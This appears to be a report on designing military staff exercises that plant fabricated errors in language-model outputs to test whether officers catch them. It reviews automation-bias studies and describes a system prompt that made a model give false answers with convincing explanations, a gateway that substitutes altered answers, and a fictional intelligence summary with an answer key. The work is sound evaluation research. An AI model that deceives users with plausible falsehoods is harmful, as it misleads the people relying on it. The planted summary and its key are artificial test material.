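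Some participants first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere, while others went straight to the landing path. Srivastava and colleagues found that people who had the background information made better initial and final judgements and were better at working out when the AI would fail. Similarly, an officer who has read the day's reports may notice a false claim in a model's summary that an officer just starting a shift would accept. However, the participants were members of the public who had done a few practice rounds, and their background information fitted on three screens.

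### Doctors with flawed ChatGPT advice

The most relevant recent trial outside the military gave doctors deliberately wrong advice from a language model. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to measure automation bias among doctors who use ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, alongside their usual references. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

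Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which doctors had received the flawed advice. They assessed each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7).

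The average covers all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not affect scores in those three, they lowered the doctors' scores by an average of about 28 points in the other three. The effect on doctors who read the flawed advice may have been larger, because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Similarly, an officer in a headquarters who never opens a model's summary should not be counted as having missed a fabrication in it, so exercise designers need to know who read which outputs.

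The trial shows that wrong advice from a language model can harm the work of trained professionals, even when they have time, other sources and the freedom to ignore it. It doesn't provide a detection rate, because the graders scored the diagnosis. A doctor who noticed the error but couldn't work out the right diagnosis would lose points, while one who believed a false detail but still reached the right diagnosis might not.

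A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). All the doctors received flawed recommendations, so the trial can't show how much of the harm from wrong advice the warnings prevented. The result does suggest that a military staff's score will depend partly on what the interface shows them. Results from an exercise that uses a plain chat window may therefore be a poor guide to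 how a staff would perform with a fielded tool that flags doubtful statements.

An experiment in radiology suggests that senior officers may catch more wrong machine advice than junior ones, but still miss much of it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

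Radiologists may have followed the AI more often than the cadets did because a mammogram can be ambiguous even to an expert, whereas the cadets had a guide that settled the answer. In a staff exercise, a false weight limit for a bridge would resemble the cadets' aircraft task, while a false claim about the enemy's intentions would be closer to the mammogram.

### Exercises in which the AI made its own mistakes

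Researchers can learn something about error-catching without controlling the errors, but they have to collect many decisions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In only 48 of the 736 decisions, a physician who was initially right saw a wrong answer from the model, and in 31 of those 48 the physician kept the right answer.

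The physicians' judgment of the citations seems to have strongly influenced whether they kept their own answers. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Exercise designers could test the effect of citations directly by attaching a plausible source to some planted fabrications and not to others.

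The US Air Force's 2025 planning experiments had a different aim. In the second, DASH-2, human staff and AI tools each produced plans for striking a set of targets with particular aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the results Major General Robert Claude gave to reporters. He said the human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But he said some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked, for subtle reasons such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Air Force claimed that in the first experiment, DASH-1, AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

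Claude concluded that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He reported the speed, the number of plans and a general judgement of whether they were usable, but not how many faulty plans a human planner would have accepted. The Air Force could have measured this by having experts agree on which plans were workable, then asking planners to choose from a mixture of workable and unworkable ones. The software teams had only two weeks to build the tools, so a finished system may make different mistakes.

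Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) came closer to observing people using a language model. They presented their study, *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, at I/ITSEC, a conference on military training and simulation. Their assistant monitored a simulated attack on a secure site, suggested what to do next and answered typed questions. The participants were ten employees of CAE, the company whose simulation they used, and none reported any military experience. Each played four sessions, with and without the assistant and with few or many threats.

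The assistant didn't help. In the busier sessions, participants investigated 84 per cent of the threats without it and 67 per cent with it. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at its text, which left less time for the simulation. They also asked it few questions, averaging one complex query or fewer per session.

Price and colleagues found several hallucinations when they read the logs afterwards. The assistant invented a location for the site's main entrance, on the north side, where there was a body of water. It also confirmed that more armed units were available, although it had been given a list with only one. The researchers measured participants' performance, workload, attention and trust, but not whether they noticed these false statements. The logs might show whether the person who asked about extra armed units then tried to send one. But participants asked different questions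 and so met different errors, which would have made their responses hard to compare. Planting the same false statement in every session would have solved this.

The assistant in the study had access to the scenario files, and participants could get it to list events that hadn't happened yet. If a staff's model could search the exercise folders, an officer might find the list of planted errors by asking an innocent question.

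### From quick decisions to staff work

Most of the controlled experiments tested one person at a time. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, found that two-person crews in a simulated flight task followed false automated instructions about as often as people working alone. The second person did not provide the extra check that staff officers hope to get from a second reader. But unlike officers in different sections of a staff, who work from different files, the two people in a crew look at the same instruments at the same time.

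The advice in the military experiments was also short. A cadet who hears "enemy" has one claim to accept or reject, while an officer reading a long model-written order may correct one false number and pass on another. Even the doctors, who had the most to read, worked on separate cases and finished in 75 minutes. No participant had to base the next day's work on a false answer, and none had spent three days reading mostly good drafts, which can make people less careful.

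The experiments also used far more wrong advice than a headquarters would expect from a good model: half of the aircraft recommendations, half of the flawed group's medical cases and 30 per cent of the later mammograms. This probably made people more wary. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers who have seen a model get hundreds of statements right might therefore follow a wrong one more readily than the cadets did. But they would also have more time, and colleagues who could contradict the model. These experiments cannot show which influence would be stronger, because none of them followed a false statement through a staff to see who stopped it.

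## Which fabrications should be planted, and how are they made?

Designers should plant the kinds of errors that the staff's own model makes, and the staff must be able to prove each one wrong with the files and people available to them. Changing one fact in a sound text is the quickest way to make a fabrication, but research on programs that search for model errors suggests that such changes can be much easier to find than a model's real mistakes. Designers should therefore study real errors first and test every fabrication on people outside the exercise.

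### Seven kinds of fabrication

Researchers have sorted language models' errors in many ways. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compare the labels in datasets used to test error detectors. Some datasets only mark a text as right or wrong. Others record whether a statement contradicts its source or merely lacks support, or name the form of the error, such as a wrong person or a faulty inference. The categories overlap, and similar names can mean different things.

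A staff exercise needs error categories that also show how an officer could catch each error, because the way an error can be caught determines which documents and people the exercise has to provide.

| Kind | Example | How a staff could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A summary cites a patrol report that nobody wrote | Look it up |
| Real source, wrong detail | A plan cites an existing order but gives the wrong revision | Look it up and read it |
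| False precision | "Fuel is at 37 per cent" when the reports mention only a shortage | Compare the summary with the reports |
| Wrong place or time | A convoy leaves at 0400 instead of 1400 | Compare it with the movement order |
| Action credited to the wrong unit | The engineers get credit for a bridge that the infantry seized | Compare it with the units' reports |
| Unsupported inference | A late supply convoy becomes evidence of a retreat | Compare it with the evidence, then judge it by knowing the work |
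| Omission | A river-crossing plan leaves out recovery vehicles | Know the work, unless a document lists what the plan needs |

Some errors fit two rows. For example, a summary might cite a real drone log but place the enemy 6 km from the location in the log. Designers can use the more specific label, here the wrong place, as long as they do so every time.

The exercise folder also affects how a staff can catch an error. An officer with a checklist for river crossings can find the missing recovery vehicles by comparing two documents. Without the checklist, only someone who has planned a crossing is likely to notice. False precision can be slow to expose because an officer may have to read every report that could contain a figure before showing that it has no source.

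### The Red Pen Review

The Red Pen Review, a classroom exercise for US marines, contains examples of most of these kinds. It is part of a 2026 course by Staff Sergeant Jesse Morgan of the Marine Corps Detachment at the Presidio of Monterey, California. Students receive three polished, AI-generated documents: a medal recommendation, a unit's procedure for marines who arrive or leave, and a summary of a training event. They have 10 to 15 minutes to mark everything they would question before signing, using a checklist of things to look for, such as orders that don't exist and numbers without a source. They then discuss their findings, and the instructor reveals the answers.

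The medal recommendation cites MARADMIN 045/26, a Marine Corps-wide administrative message that the answer key lists as invented. The procedure cites a real order, MCO 1000.6A, with the wrong revision letter, so a student who only confirms that the order exists will miss the error. The procedure also omits the medical, dental and finance offices that new arrivals usually have to visit. The key labels this kind of omission the most dangerous error, because students can't find it by looking up a reference. The training summary credits a unit of the logistics section with a radio network that the communications section set up, and it gives a qualification rate of 98.7 per cent, which is more precise than the source data could support.

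The key also lists what is right in each document, such as the format of the medal recommendation, so that students don't strike out correct text. Some of its "errors" are matters of style, including the words "tireless" and "selfless". These are useful in a writing lesson, but a staff exercise should leave them out because they have no true fact to record beside them.

The key may be wrong about the invented message. The Marine Corps numbers these messages consecutively and had reached *MARADMIN 052/26* (2026) by 19 February 2026, so it probably issued a 045/26 too, perhaps after the key was written. Another version of the exercise lists 612/24 as non-existent, and that can't be because the message came after the key. According to *MARADMIN 028/24* (2024), message 602/24 dates from 17 December 2024, and *MARADMIN 625/24* (2024) followed six days later, so 612/24 was probably issued between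 them. A student who looked up either number would probably find a real message about something else, and an instructor who relied on the key might mark the student wrong for saying that the message exists.

The two versions also differ on MCO 1000.6A, which is listed in one as existing under a different revision letter and in the other as nonexistent. Somebody who didn't write the fabrications should therefore check every entry in an answer key shortly before the exercise, including those that list a source as nonexistent.

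The Red Pen Review is classroom training, and no measured result from it appears to be public. According to the instructor's notes, most students miss at least one invented reference, but the notes give no counts. Any scores would also be inflated, because the students have a checklist and know that the documents contain errors.

### Three ways of making them

Designers can collect errors that the model has really made, write fabrications by hand, or have a model produce them.

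To collect real errors, designers run the staff's model on the exercise documents beforehand and have specialists check each output. This gives the most realistic material but takes a lot of work. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which describes a new test for error detectors, gives the reasons for inserting errors instead: natural ones are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models, and cost a lot to label. If one output in 200 contains an error, specialists have to check about 4,000 outputs to collect 20. They will also miss the best-hidden errors, so those never reach the exercise.

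Designers can make errors more frequent by giving the model a harder task. Belikova and Rykov call these errors semi-natural, because the model makes them under conditions that somebody arranged. One collection, PsiloQA, was built by withholding the text that the model needed to answer a question. The Red Pen Review similarly suggests that instructors who want new documents give the model too little context. But a collection made this way will contain too many errors caused by missing information. A model that has no patrol report may invent one, but this reveals little about how it misreads a report it does have.

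Writing fabrications by hand gives designers the most control. They can choose a fact that matters to the scenario, such as the enemy's location, change "west" to "east" in a checked summary, and know exactly where the error is. But a model that made this error itself would probably have built on it in the next paragraph, for instance by recommending patrols in the east. If the designer changes only the one word, the summary contradicts itself and an officer can catch the error without opening a source.

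A model can also write the false text itself. Hunter and colleagues used a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user doesn't see, to make GPT-4o mini give false answers with short, convincing explanations. Asked which heart disorder causes a particular sound, it named aortic stenosis instead of atrial septal defect, with a fluent explanation. Without the instruction, it typically gave the right answer. This method takes seconds, but if the model runs live under such an instruction, designers don't choose the errors and so can't prepare an answer key in advance. The model may also add unrequested errors.

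Models also tend to produce only the kinds of errors that their instructions describe. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) used models to write faulty computer code in four categories and acknowledges that these don't cover some common real mistakes, such as counts that are off by one. A headquarters that asks a model only for wrong names and numbers will get no errors of omission.

A mixture of the three methods probably works best. The designers collect a few dozen real errors to learn what the model gets wrong and how it words its mistakes. They choose new false details that follow the same patterns and fit the scenario. Then they give a model the correct text, tell it which fact to change, and ask it to rewrite anything that depends on that fact. Finally, they compare the two versions line by line and either record each difference in the answer key or remove it.

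### Do manufactured errors resemble real ones?

The evidence comes mainly from tests of error-detecting programs, and the clearest comparison found a large gap between detection of real and planted errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, had the model Gemini 3 Pro describe 1,000 images in captions that averaged more than 200 words. Human annotators corrected its mistakes, which showed where the real errors were and produced clean captions. Another model then inserted false details into the clean captions. The researchers gave various models the images with both the original and the altered captions, and asked them to mark the wrong words.

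GPT-5.4 found 61 per cent of the wrong words in the planted errors but only 9 per cent in the real ones. Gemini 3 Pro found 66 and 10 per cent. Gemini might have overlooked its own mistakes because it misread the same image twice, but this can't explain GPT-5.4's result. The gap remained when both sets contained the same kind of error, such as a wrong number of objects, where GPT-5.4 found 63 per cent of the planted words and 13 per cent of the real ones. Wang and colleagues think planted errors are easier to find because they are small changes to a clean text, whereas real errors are connected to everything else the model wrote.

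The models that did best on planted errors also tended to do best on real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86. So imperfect fabrications may still show which of two checkers is better, as with the airport X-rays.

A second result suggests that skill at finding planted errors can carry over to real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector only on errors inserted into scientific peer reviews, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had identified 20 genuine errors. The detector found all 20, but with a false alarm rate of 22 per cent. If that rate is per review, the detector wrongly flagged about 250 sound reviews.

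*HALLMARK* (2026) compared surface features of synthetic and real-world fabricated citations. For six of nine kinds, it found no significant difference in title length, number of authors or year. This is only weak evidence that the two are alike, because the collection had just 108 real-world examples and small samples can hide differences, as *HALLMARK* acknowledges.

How a fabrication is made also seems to affect how hard it is to detect. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a detector that compares the meaning of an answer with its source. When researchers created errors by swapping answers between questions, the detector caught them without false alarms. On HaluEval, a collection of errors written by ChatGPT, its false alarm rate was 100 per cent. Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval as synthetic, because its builders had the model generate false answers for it, although *The Semantic Illusion*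 treats its errors as real. The comparison therefore better supports the conclusion that fabrications written by a model are harder to detect than text pasted in from elsewhere. *HALLMARK* also supports this conclusion. GPT-5.1 had a detection score of 0.85 for false citations made by altering existing ones and 0.66 for those written by a model.

Real errors can also come in groups. *OptArgus* (2026) examined 6,292 mathematical models of planning problems that AI systems had built. Some were correct and some had one mistake, but many had several overlapping mistakes. Planting exactly one fabrication in each affected document would therefore also be unrealistic. An officer who finds one error in a real output has good reason to look for more, and designers can test whether staffs do this by planting two or three in the same document.

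Real errors aren't always subtler than synthetic ones. According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from machine-translation systems' real errors, some of which had nothing to do with the original text. Anyone who could read both languages would easily notice errors like these.

None of these studies compared how well people find planted and real errors. A headquarters can run its own small comparison by giving officers from another unit a mixture of both, along with the source documents. If the officers catch far more of the planted errors, or can tell the two kinds apart, the designers should rewrite the planted ones.

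### Setting the difficulty

A fabrication that every officer spots, or that nobody could spot, reveals little about a staff. Two people who know the work, but did not write the fabrications, can independently rate each one as low, medium or high on three scales:

- Plausibility is how likely a competent officer would be to believe the statement without checking it.
- Checkability is how easily the staff could disprove it. A false grid reference is highly checkable if the correct one is in a report that the summary cites, and less so if an officer has to combine three documents.
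- Consequence is how much harm would follow if the commander acted on it.

These ratings should vary independently. If all the serious errors are also easy to check, a staff that catches only the easy ones could appear to be good at prioritising. Hunter and colleagues recommend varying the severity of errors when investigators can't say beforehand how bad advice has to be before a person would do better without it. Including both small and large errors would also show which ones the staff let through.

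The ratings are guesses until somebody tests the fabrications. A pilot can test them in two steps, using officers who will not take part in the exercise and who agree to keep the pilot secret. The officers first read the output without source documents and mark whatever looks wrong. If most of them mark the fabrication, it is probably too obvious. They then receive the exercise folder, learn that the output contains an error, and look for it. If nobody finds it, the error is too well hidden or the folder lacks the evidence.

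Wang and colleagues automated something like the first step. A second model read each altered caption without the image, and they removed any planted error it could spot from the text alone. The model that had inserted the errors then tried again, using this feedback. After two rounds, GPT-5.2 could find 53 per cent of the planted words when given the image, down from 75 per cent. A third round made almost no difference. The planted errors were still far easier to find than the real ones, of which GPT-5.2 found 8 per cent.

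Designers should keep some obvious fabrications, because models sometimes make obvious mistakes. They should not give much weight to small differences in detection rates in the pilot. If five out of ten officers find an error, the true detection rate for similar officers could be from about 19 to 81 per cent.

Before the exercise, someone from exercise control should sit at a player's desk, log in with a player's account, and disprove each fabrication in the time the staff will have. The report that disproves a fabrication may be on a network the logistics section can't access, or may arrive an hour after the order goes out. If only one section can see the evidence, the answer key should note that.

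### A worked example

The following one-page intelligence summary is fictional, as are the reports it cites. It contains five fabrications.

> Intelligence summary, 12 May, 0600
>
> 1. The enemy's 4th Brigade remains north of the River Lenn. At 0340 a patrol from A Company counted 11 tanks in the quarry (Patrol Report 14). The crews had put up camouflage nets and were resting.
>
> 2. At 0415 a drone filmed six bridging vehicles on Ferry Road, 3 km east of Mill Bridge (Drone Log 7). Mill Bridge is destroyed.
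>
> 3. Two of the brigade's battalions asked for fuel overnight (Signals Summary 9). The brigade is down to 37 per cent of its normal stock.
>
> 4. All civilians have left Lenn village, on the north bank (Police Liaison Report 22).
>
> 5. The rain will stop by midday (Weather Report 6). The brigade will probably bridge the river tonight.

In the answer key, the ratings are for plausibility, checkability and consequence, in that order.

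| False statement | Kind | True facts and where to find them | What counts as a catch | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patrol came from A Company | Wrong unit | It came from B Company (Patrol Report 14) | Saying it wasn't A Company's patrol | High, high, low |
| The vehicles are east of Mill Bridge | Wrong place | They are 3 km west of it (Drone Log 7) | Saying the position is wrong | High, high, high |
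| Fuel is at 37 per cent | False precision | No report gives a figure | Saying the figure has no source | Medium, medium, medium |
| Police Liaison Report 22 says all civilians have left | Invented source | The reports end at number 18, and about 200 people remain (Report 17) | Saying that Report 22 doesn't exist or that civilians remain | High, high, high |
| The brigade will probably cross tonight | Unsupported inference | The current will be too fast for the enemy's bridge until 14 May (Engineer Report 5 and the guide to enemy equipment) | Saying that the current rules out a crossing tonight | High, low, high |

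The error about A Company matters least, although it would lead an officer with questions about the tanks to call the wrong people. If the commander believes the error about the village, he may approve artillery fire on 200 civilians. The two errors are about equally easy to check, so a staff that catches the one about A Company but misses the one about the village probably didn't check the most dangerous statements first.

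The last fabrication is the hardest to catch. Tanks, bridging vehicles and better weather all make a crossing seem likely, and neither the engineer report nor the equipment guide appears in the summary. An officer has to know that the speed of the current matters, find that speed in one document, and compare it with a limit in another. In the pilot, a military engineer might see the problem immediately while everyone else misses it. If so, the designers should either include in the exercise staff an engineer who normally reads these summaries, or accept that the fabrication tests whether anyone thinks to ask one.

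Putting five fabrications on one page shows the different kinds, but in a real exercise it would soon reveal the test. Designers would instead spread them over several days, among many clean outputs. They should also keep the original summary so that exercise control can correct the record as soon as a false statement is no longer needed.

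## How is the exercise run so that the staff meet the errors in normal work?

Exercise control can deliver fabrications through the staff's usual AI tool, at random times and among many clean outputs, while officers do their normal work. The hardest choice is how many to plant, because a two-day exercise needs enough fabrications to measure how often the staff catch them, but people who keep meeting errors look harder for the next one. A staff will therefore probably catch a larger share of errors in an exercise than in ordinary work with a good model.

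### Choosing the setting

| Setting | Control over what people read | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wargame | High: players read a few documents each turn | Real decisions under time limits, but little routine paperwork | Several groups can play the same turns |
| Command-post exercise | Low: officers choose what to open, ask and pass on | Close to a working headquarters, with shifts and fatigue | Usually one staff, once |
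| Test event | High: testers fix the task and the software | The real tool, but users know that someone is evaluating it | Many crews can repeat the task |

Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes a November 2025 wargame that would have suited planted errors well. Two groups of 16 officers entered their units' moves, and a language model worked out the results. Each turn took 15 to 25 minutes. The model returned 800 to 1,200 words containing 100 to 200 data points, and the officers checked the output in huddles of 60 to 90 seconds, less than a second per data point. They corrected the model repeatedly, for example when it underestimated enemy missiles, but the article doesn't report how many errors they caught or missed. A designer could have put one false fuel figure into a turn and seen within half an hour whether it changed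 the next move.

Researchers have used wargames for experiments before. CNA, an American research organisation, worked on a project for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to show how a wargame could test what helps scattered teams develop a common picture of events.

Officers in a command-post exercise have a lot to read. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in which 61 students acted as a division staff while a model wrote the documents of the corps headquarters above them. Intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. A designer could hide a few fabrications in documents that long, but couldn't be sure that anyone would read the pages containing them.

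That exercise also shows why designers should check what exercise control writes with AI. If the model had invented a rocket launcher in a corps summary, the students might have had nothing to check it against, because the summary was part of the scenario. The launcher would have counted as real in the exercise, even if an officer correctly suspected that the model had made it up.

A test event makes it easier to give many crews the same fabrication, but it can also lead them to expect errors. Aircraft certification has the same weakness, because test pilots who practise rare failures know that the flight plan includes them. Test pilots are also usually better than the average pilot, so testers of an AI tool should recruit ordinary officers, including inexperienced ones.

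A headquarters that wants to know how its own staff checks AI outputs needs a command-post exercise. If it wants to compare two ways of checking, a wargame or test event will give a clearer answer, because several groups can do the same task.

### Scripted events that call for a response

An observer can watch an aircrew or military team all day without seeing the skill they came to assess. In event-based training, designers choose a skill, script events that require it, and list beforehand what a competent crew would do, so observers know when to watch and what to record. Milham, Barnett and Oser (2000), in *Application of an Event-Based Situation Awareness Methodology*, applied this approach to people's grasp of what is going on around them, which nobody can observe directly. They note that evaluators can also use events that arise naturally. In a staff exercise, these would include the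 model's unplanted errors, but someone would have to find those first.

A related method called testable responses comes from flight simulation. Designers create a situation in which anyone who understands what is happening has to do something visible. Airline crews in a NASA simulator met nine of these situations during a three-leg flight. In one, they overheard radio messages suggesting that another aircraft was still on the runway where they were about to land. The expected response was to break off the landing, but pilots often asked the controller or each other for confirmation instead. In another, the controller failed to turn them towards the runway. The crews seemed to notice but did little because they were reluctant to assume the controller had made a mistake.

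Staff officers may show similar deference to a model, or to the senior officer who forwarded its output. Designers should therefore plan for partial responses, such as a quiet question to a colleague, as well as open challenges. They should also plant errors that would change what the staff do if noticed. An officer who notices that a model's summary overstates a bridge's load limit will reroute the tanks or call the engineers. A wrong date in the summary's heading might change nothing, so nobody could tell from the staff's actions whether anyone had noticed it.

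The staff's actions can still mislead evaluators about whether they caught the error. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports that operators who understand their situation better tend to perform better and make fewer errors. But people also do the right thing by luck or for other reasons. The staff might reroute the tanks because of enemy artillery and never notice the false limit, so evaluators also need to know which documents officers opened and what they said.

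### Placing the fabrication between the model and the user

Officers should see a planted error in the same window and format as any other answer. One way to do this is with a gateway, a program that passes requests from the staff's tool to the model and returns the answers. It usually leaves the answers unchanged, but when an officer makes a request that the designers have prepared for, such as the morning ammunition summary, it returns the designers' text instead of the model's. The designers don't alter the delivery notes behind the summary, so the staff have accurate records to check it against.

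The gateway should deliver prepared clean outputs in the same way as altered ones. If altered answers took eight seconds to appear and ordinary ones took three, officers might learn to check only the slow ones.

A chat model normally receives the earlier conversation with each follow-up question. If the gateway changes only what the officer sees, the model still has its original, correct answer and may repeat it when the officer asks for a source. The planted error would then be exposed even though nobody had checked it. To prevent this, the gateway can also put the altered answer into the conversation sent to the model. The model may then defend the false figure or correct it, as it might with its own mistake, and the log should record which it did.

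A planted error can also spread through saved files. In the division exercise, instructors fed the model's summaries back to it, and by the third day it was projecting enemy movements five days ahead. If one of those summaries had contained a planted error, the model could have repeated it in any later document. Control can keep altered outputs out of the files the model searches. If the headquarters normally saves everything there, control can instead let the altered outputs be saved and search later outputs for the error. Either way, the exercise should run on a network separate from live systems.

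Fixed delivery times often fail because the staff are early, late or busy with something else. Flight-simulator researchers had this problem when a pilot flew more slowly than expected and never met the aircraft that was supposed to threaten a collision. They solved it with software that adjusted the other aircraft according to the pilot's position. Similarly, the gateway can deliver a fabrication when an officer asks for the relevant summary. If nobody asks, control can prompt a request with an inject, such as a message from a battalion commander asking how many shells are left.

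### Letting chance decide who receives what

Choosing at random when each planted error appears makes it harder for the staff to guess when the next one is coming. It also separates the effect of an error's subtlety from the effect of workload. If designers choose the times, they may save the subtlest errors for the busiest hours, and then nobody can tell whether the staff missed them because they were too subtle or because everyone was too busy.

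In a staff college or test event, several cells (small groups of officers who work on one kind of problem) can do the same task, so designers can randomly choose which cells receive a false version of an output and which receive a clean one. In a single headquarters, the cells do different jobs, so the intelligence cell is a poor comparison for the logistics cell. Designers can instead pair two outputs that the same cell will receive under similar conditions, such as the ammunition summaries on two successive mornings. They prepare a clean and a false version of both summaries and toss a coin to decide which morning gets the false one. The cell's responses to the clean versions show how often it objects when nothing is wrong.

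The 2025 wargame shows what can go wrong without random assignment. Small Wars Journal reports that the officers with AI completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without it completed one or two, and that the AI users identified 40 per cent more risks. But the article mentions no random assignment, and the officers with AI had received special training, so they may have been better prepared or keener than the others.

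Differences in skill may matter even more when the task is to find errors. *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction*, by Aich, an instructor at the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School, describes how students there built AI planning tools and used them in an amphibious planning exercise in February 2026. Aich observed that students with weaker planning skills often struggled to recognise flawed outputs, while those who knew the work spotted them quickly. This is a teacher's impression, and nobody planted errors to test it. If it is right, three good planners in one cell could hide the effect of whatever the designers wanted to compare. Designers who have several cells should pair those with similar experience, then toss a coin to decide which cell in each pair gets which condition.

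An officer who finds a false figure will normally warn the other cells. Exercise control shouldn't forbid this, because commanders want their officers to do it. But the warning makes everyone check harder, and a cell that finds the same error after hearing about it hasn't found it independently. When several staffs take part, control can put them in separate buildings with separate chat channels. Within one headquarters, it can record who warned whom and count catches made after a warning separately. If officers report doubts to a help desk, the desk should acknowledge right and wrong reports in the same words, so that its replies don't reveal which errors were planted.

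### Time pressure, logs and observers

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, calls for experiments that vary stress, fatigue and tempo at combat training centres and in wargames, and measure how soldiers use AI. He suggests that a unit short of sleep might make many more AI-related errors than a rested one, which a staff exercise could test.

Designers can vary time pressure by changing how long the staff have before they must act on an output. An officer might have 15 minutes to use one ammunition summary in a fire plan and two hours to use another. The designers should randomly choose which planted errors get the short deadline, or at least match the errors under each deadline for difficulty. Otherwise the staff might seem to check badly under pressure when the errors they met were just harder to catch.

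The tool and the file system can log who opened an output and when, which source documents they looked at, what they asked the model, what they changed and where they sent the result. All the clocks have to be synchronized, because a difference of five minutes could make a warning seem to arrive before the discovery that prompted it.

Computer logs don't record doubts that staff only voice aloud. Hay describes NASA experiments in which crews with automated checklists talked less before making decisions than crews with paper ones, and followed incorrect cues more often. Officers who normally find errors by arguing about a draft may also talk less when a model has written it. Observers should therefore record who discusses an output with whom, even if nobody finds anything wrong.

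Observers in the room should not know which outputs are false, because they might tip off an officer by looking up or moving closer just as the officer reaches the false sentence. They can write down every doubt anyone expresses about any AI output, and evaluators can compare these notes with the answer key later. Observers also need practice, because one may record a raised eyebrow that another ignores. Baker and Dismukes (2002) discuss how to train airline instructors to assess crews reliably. Before a headquarters exercise, observers could all take notes on the same recorded planning session and then resolve their differences.

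People also behave differently when somebody is watching. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Miyazaki in which people detected targets better overall when they were video recorded, although rare targets were still harder to find. Observers should be present in every cell from the first hour, so that the staff never take their arrival as a sign that something is about to happen. Even then, the staff may check somewhat better than they would unobserved.

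### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Psychologists have mostly used pictures to study how people miss rare targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in images somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. Wolfe and colleagues thought that people who keep correctly answering "no" gradually spend less time on each search.

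Fleck and Mitroff (2007) proposed in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people who miss a rare target have often seen it, but too late to stop themselves pressing the wrong key. They had 20 young adults search for tools among other objects, and gave half of them a key to correct their previous answer. People without this key missed 10 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31 per cent when only 2 per cent of displays did. People with the key missed 4 and 10 per cent respectively, a difference that chance could explain.

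Each group had only ten people, so Fleck and Mitroff couldn't rule out a real increase from 4 to 10 per cent. That limits how much the result can reassure a headquarters, even though officers usually have longer than a few seconds to change their minds. Professionals who work more slowly also seem to miss rare targets. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed a smaller share. No patient was waiting for a result in that session, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

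Inattention may be one cause. As its title suggests, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to people's thoughts drifting from the task. The thoughts of an officer on a night shift who has read 40 sound drafts in a row could easily drift during the next one.

People are also more likely to miss a kind of target they rarely meet. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A staff that often finds wrong numbers but rarely meets omissions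 might similarly become poor at noticing omissions. Designers should therefore plant the different kinds of error in roughly the proportions in which the model makes them.

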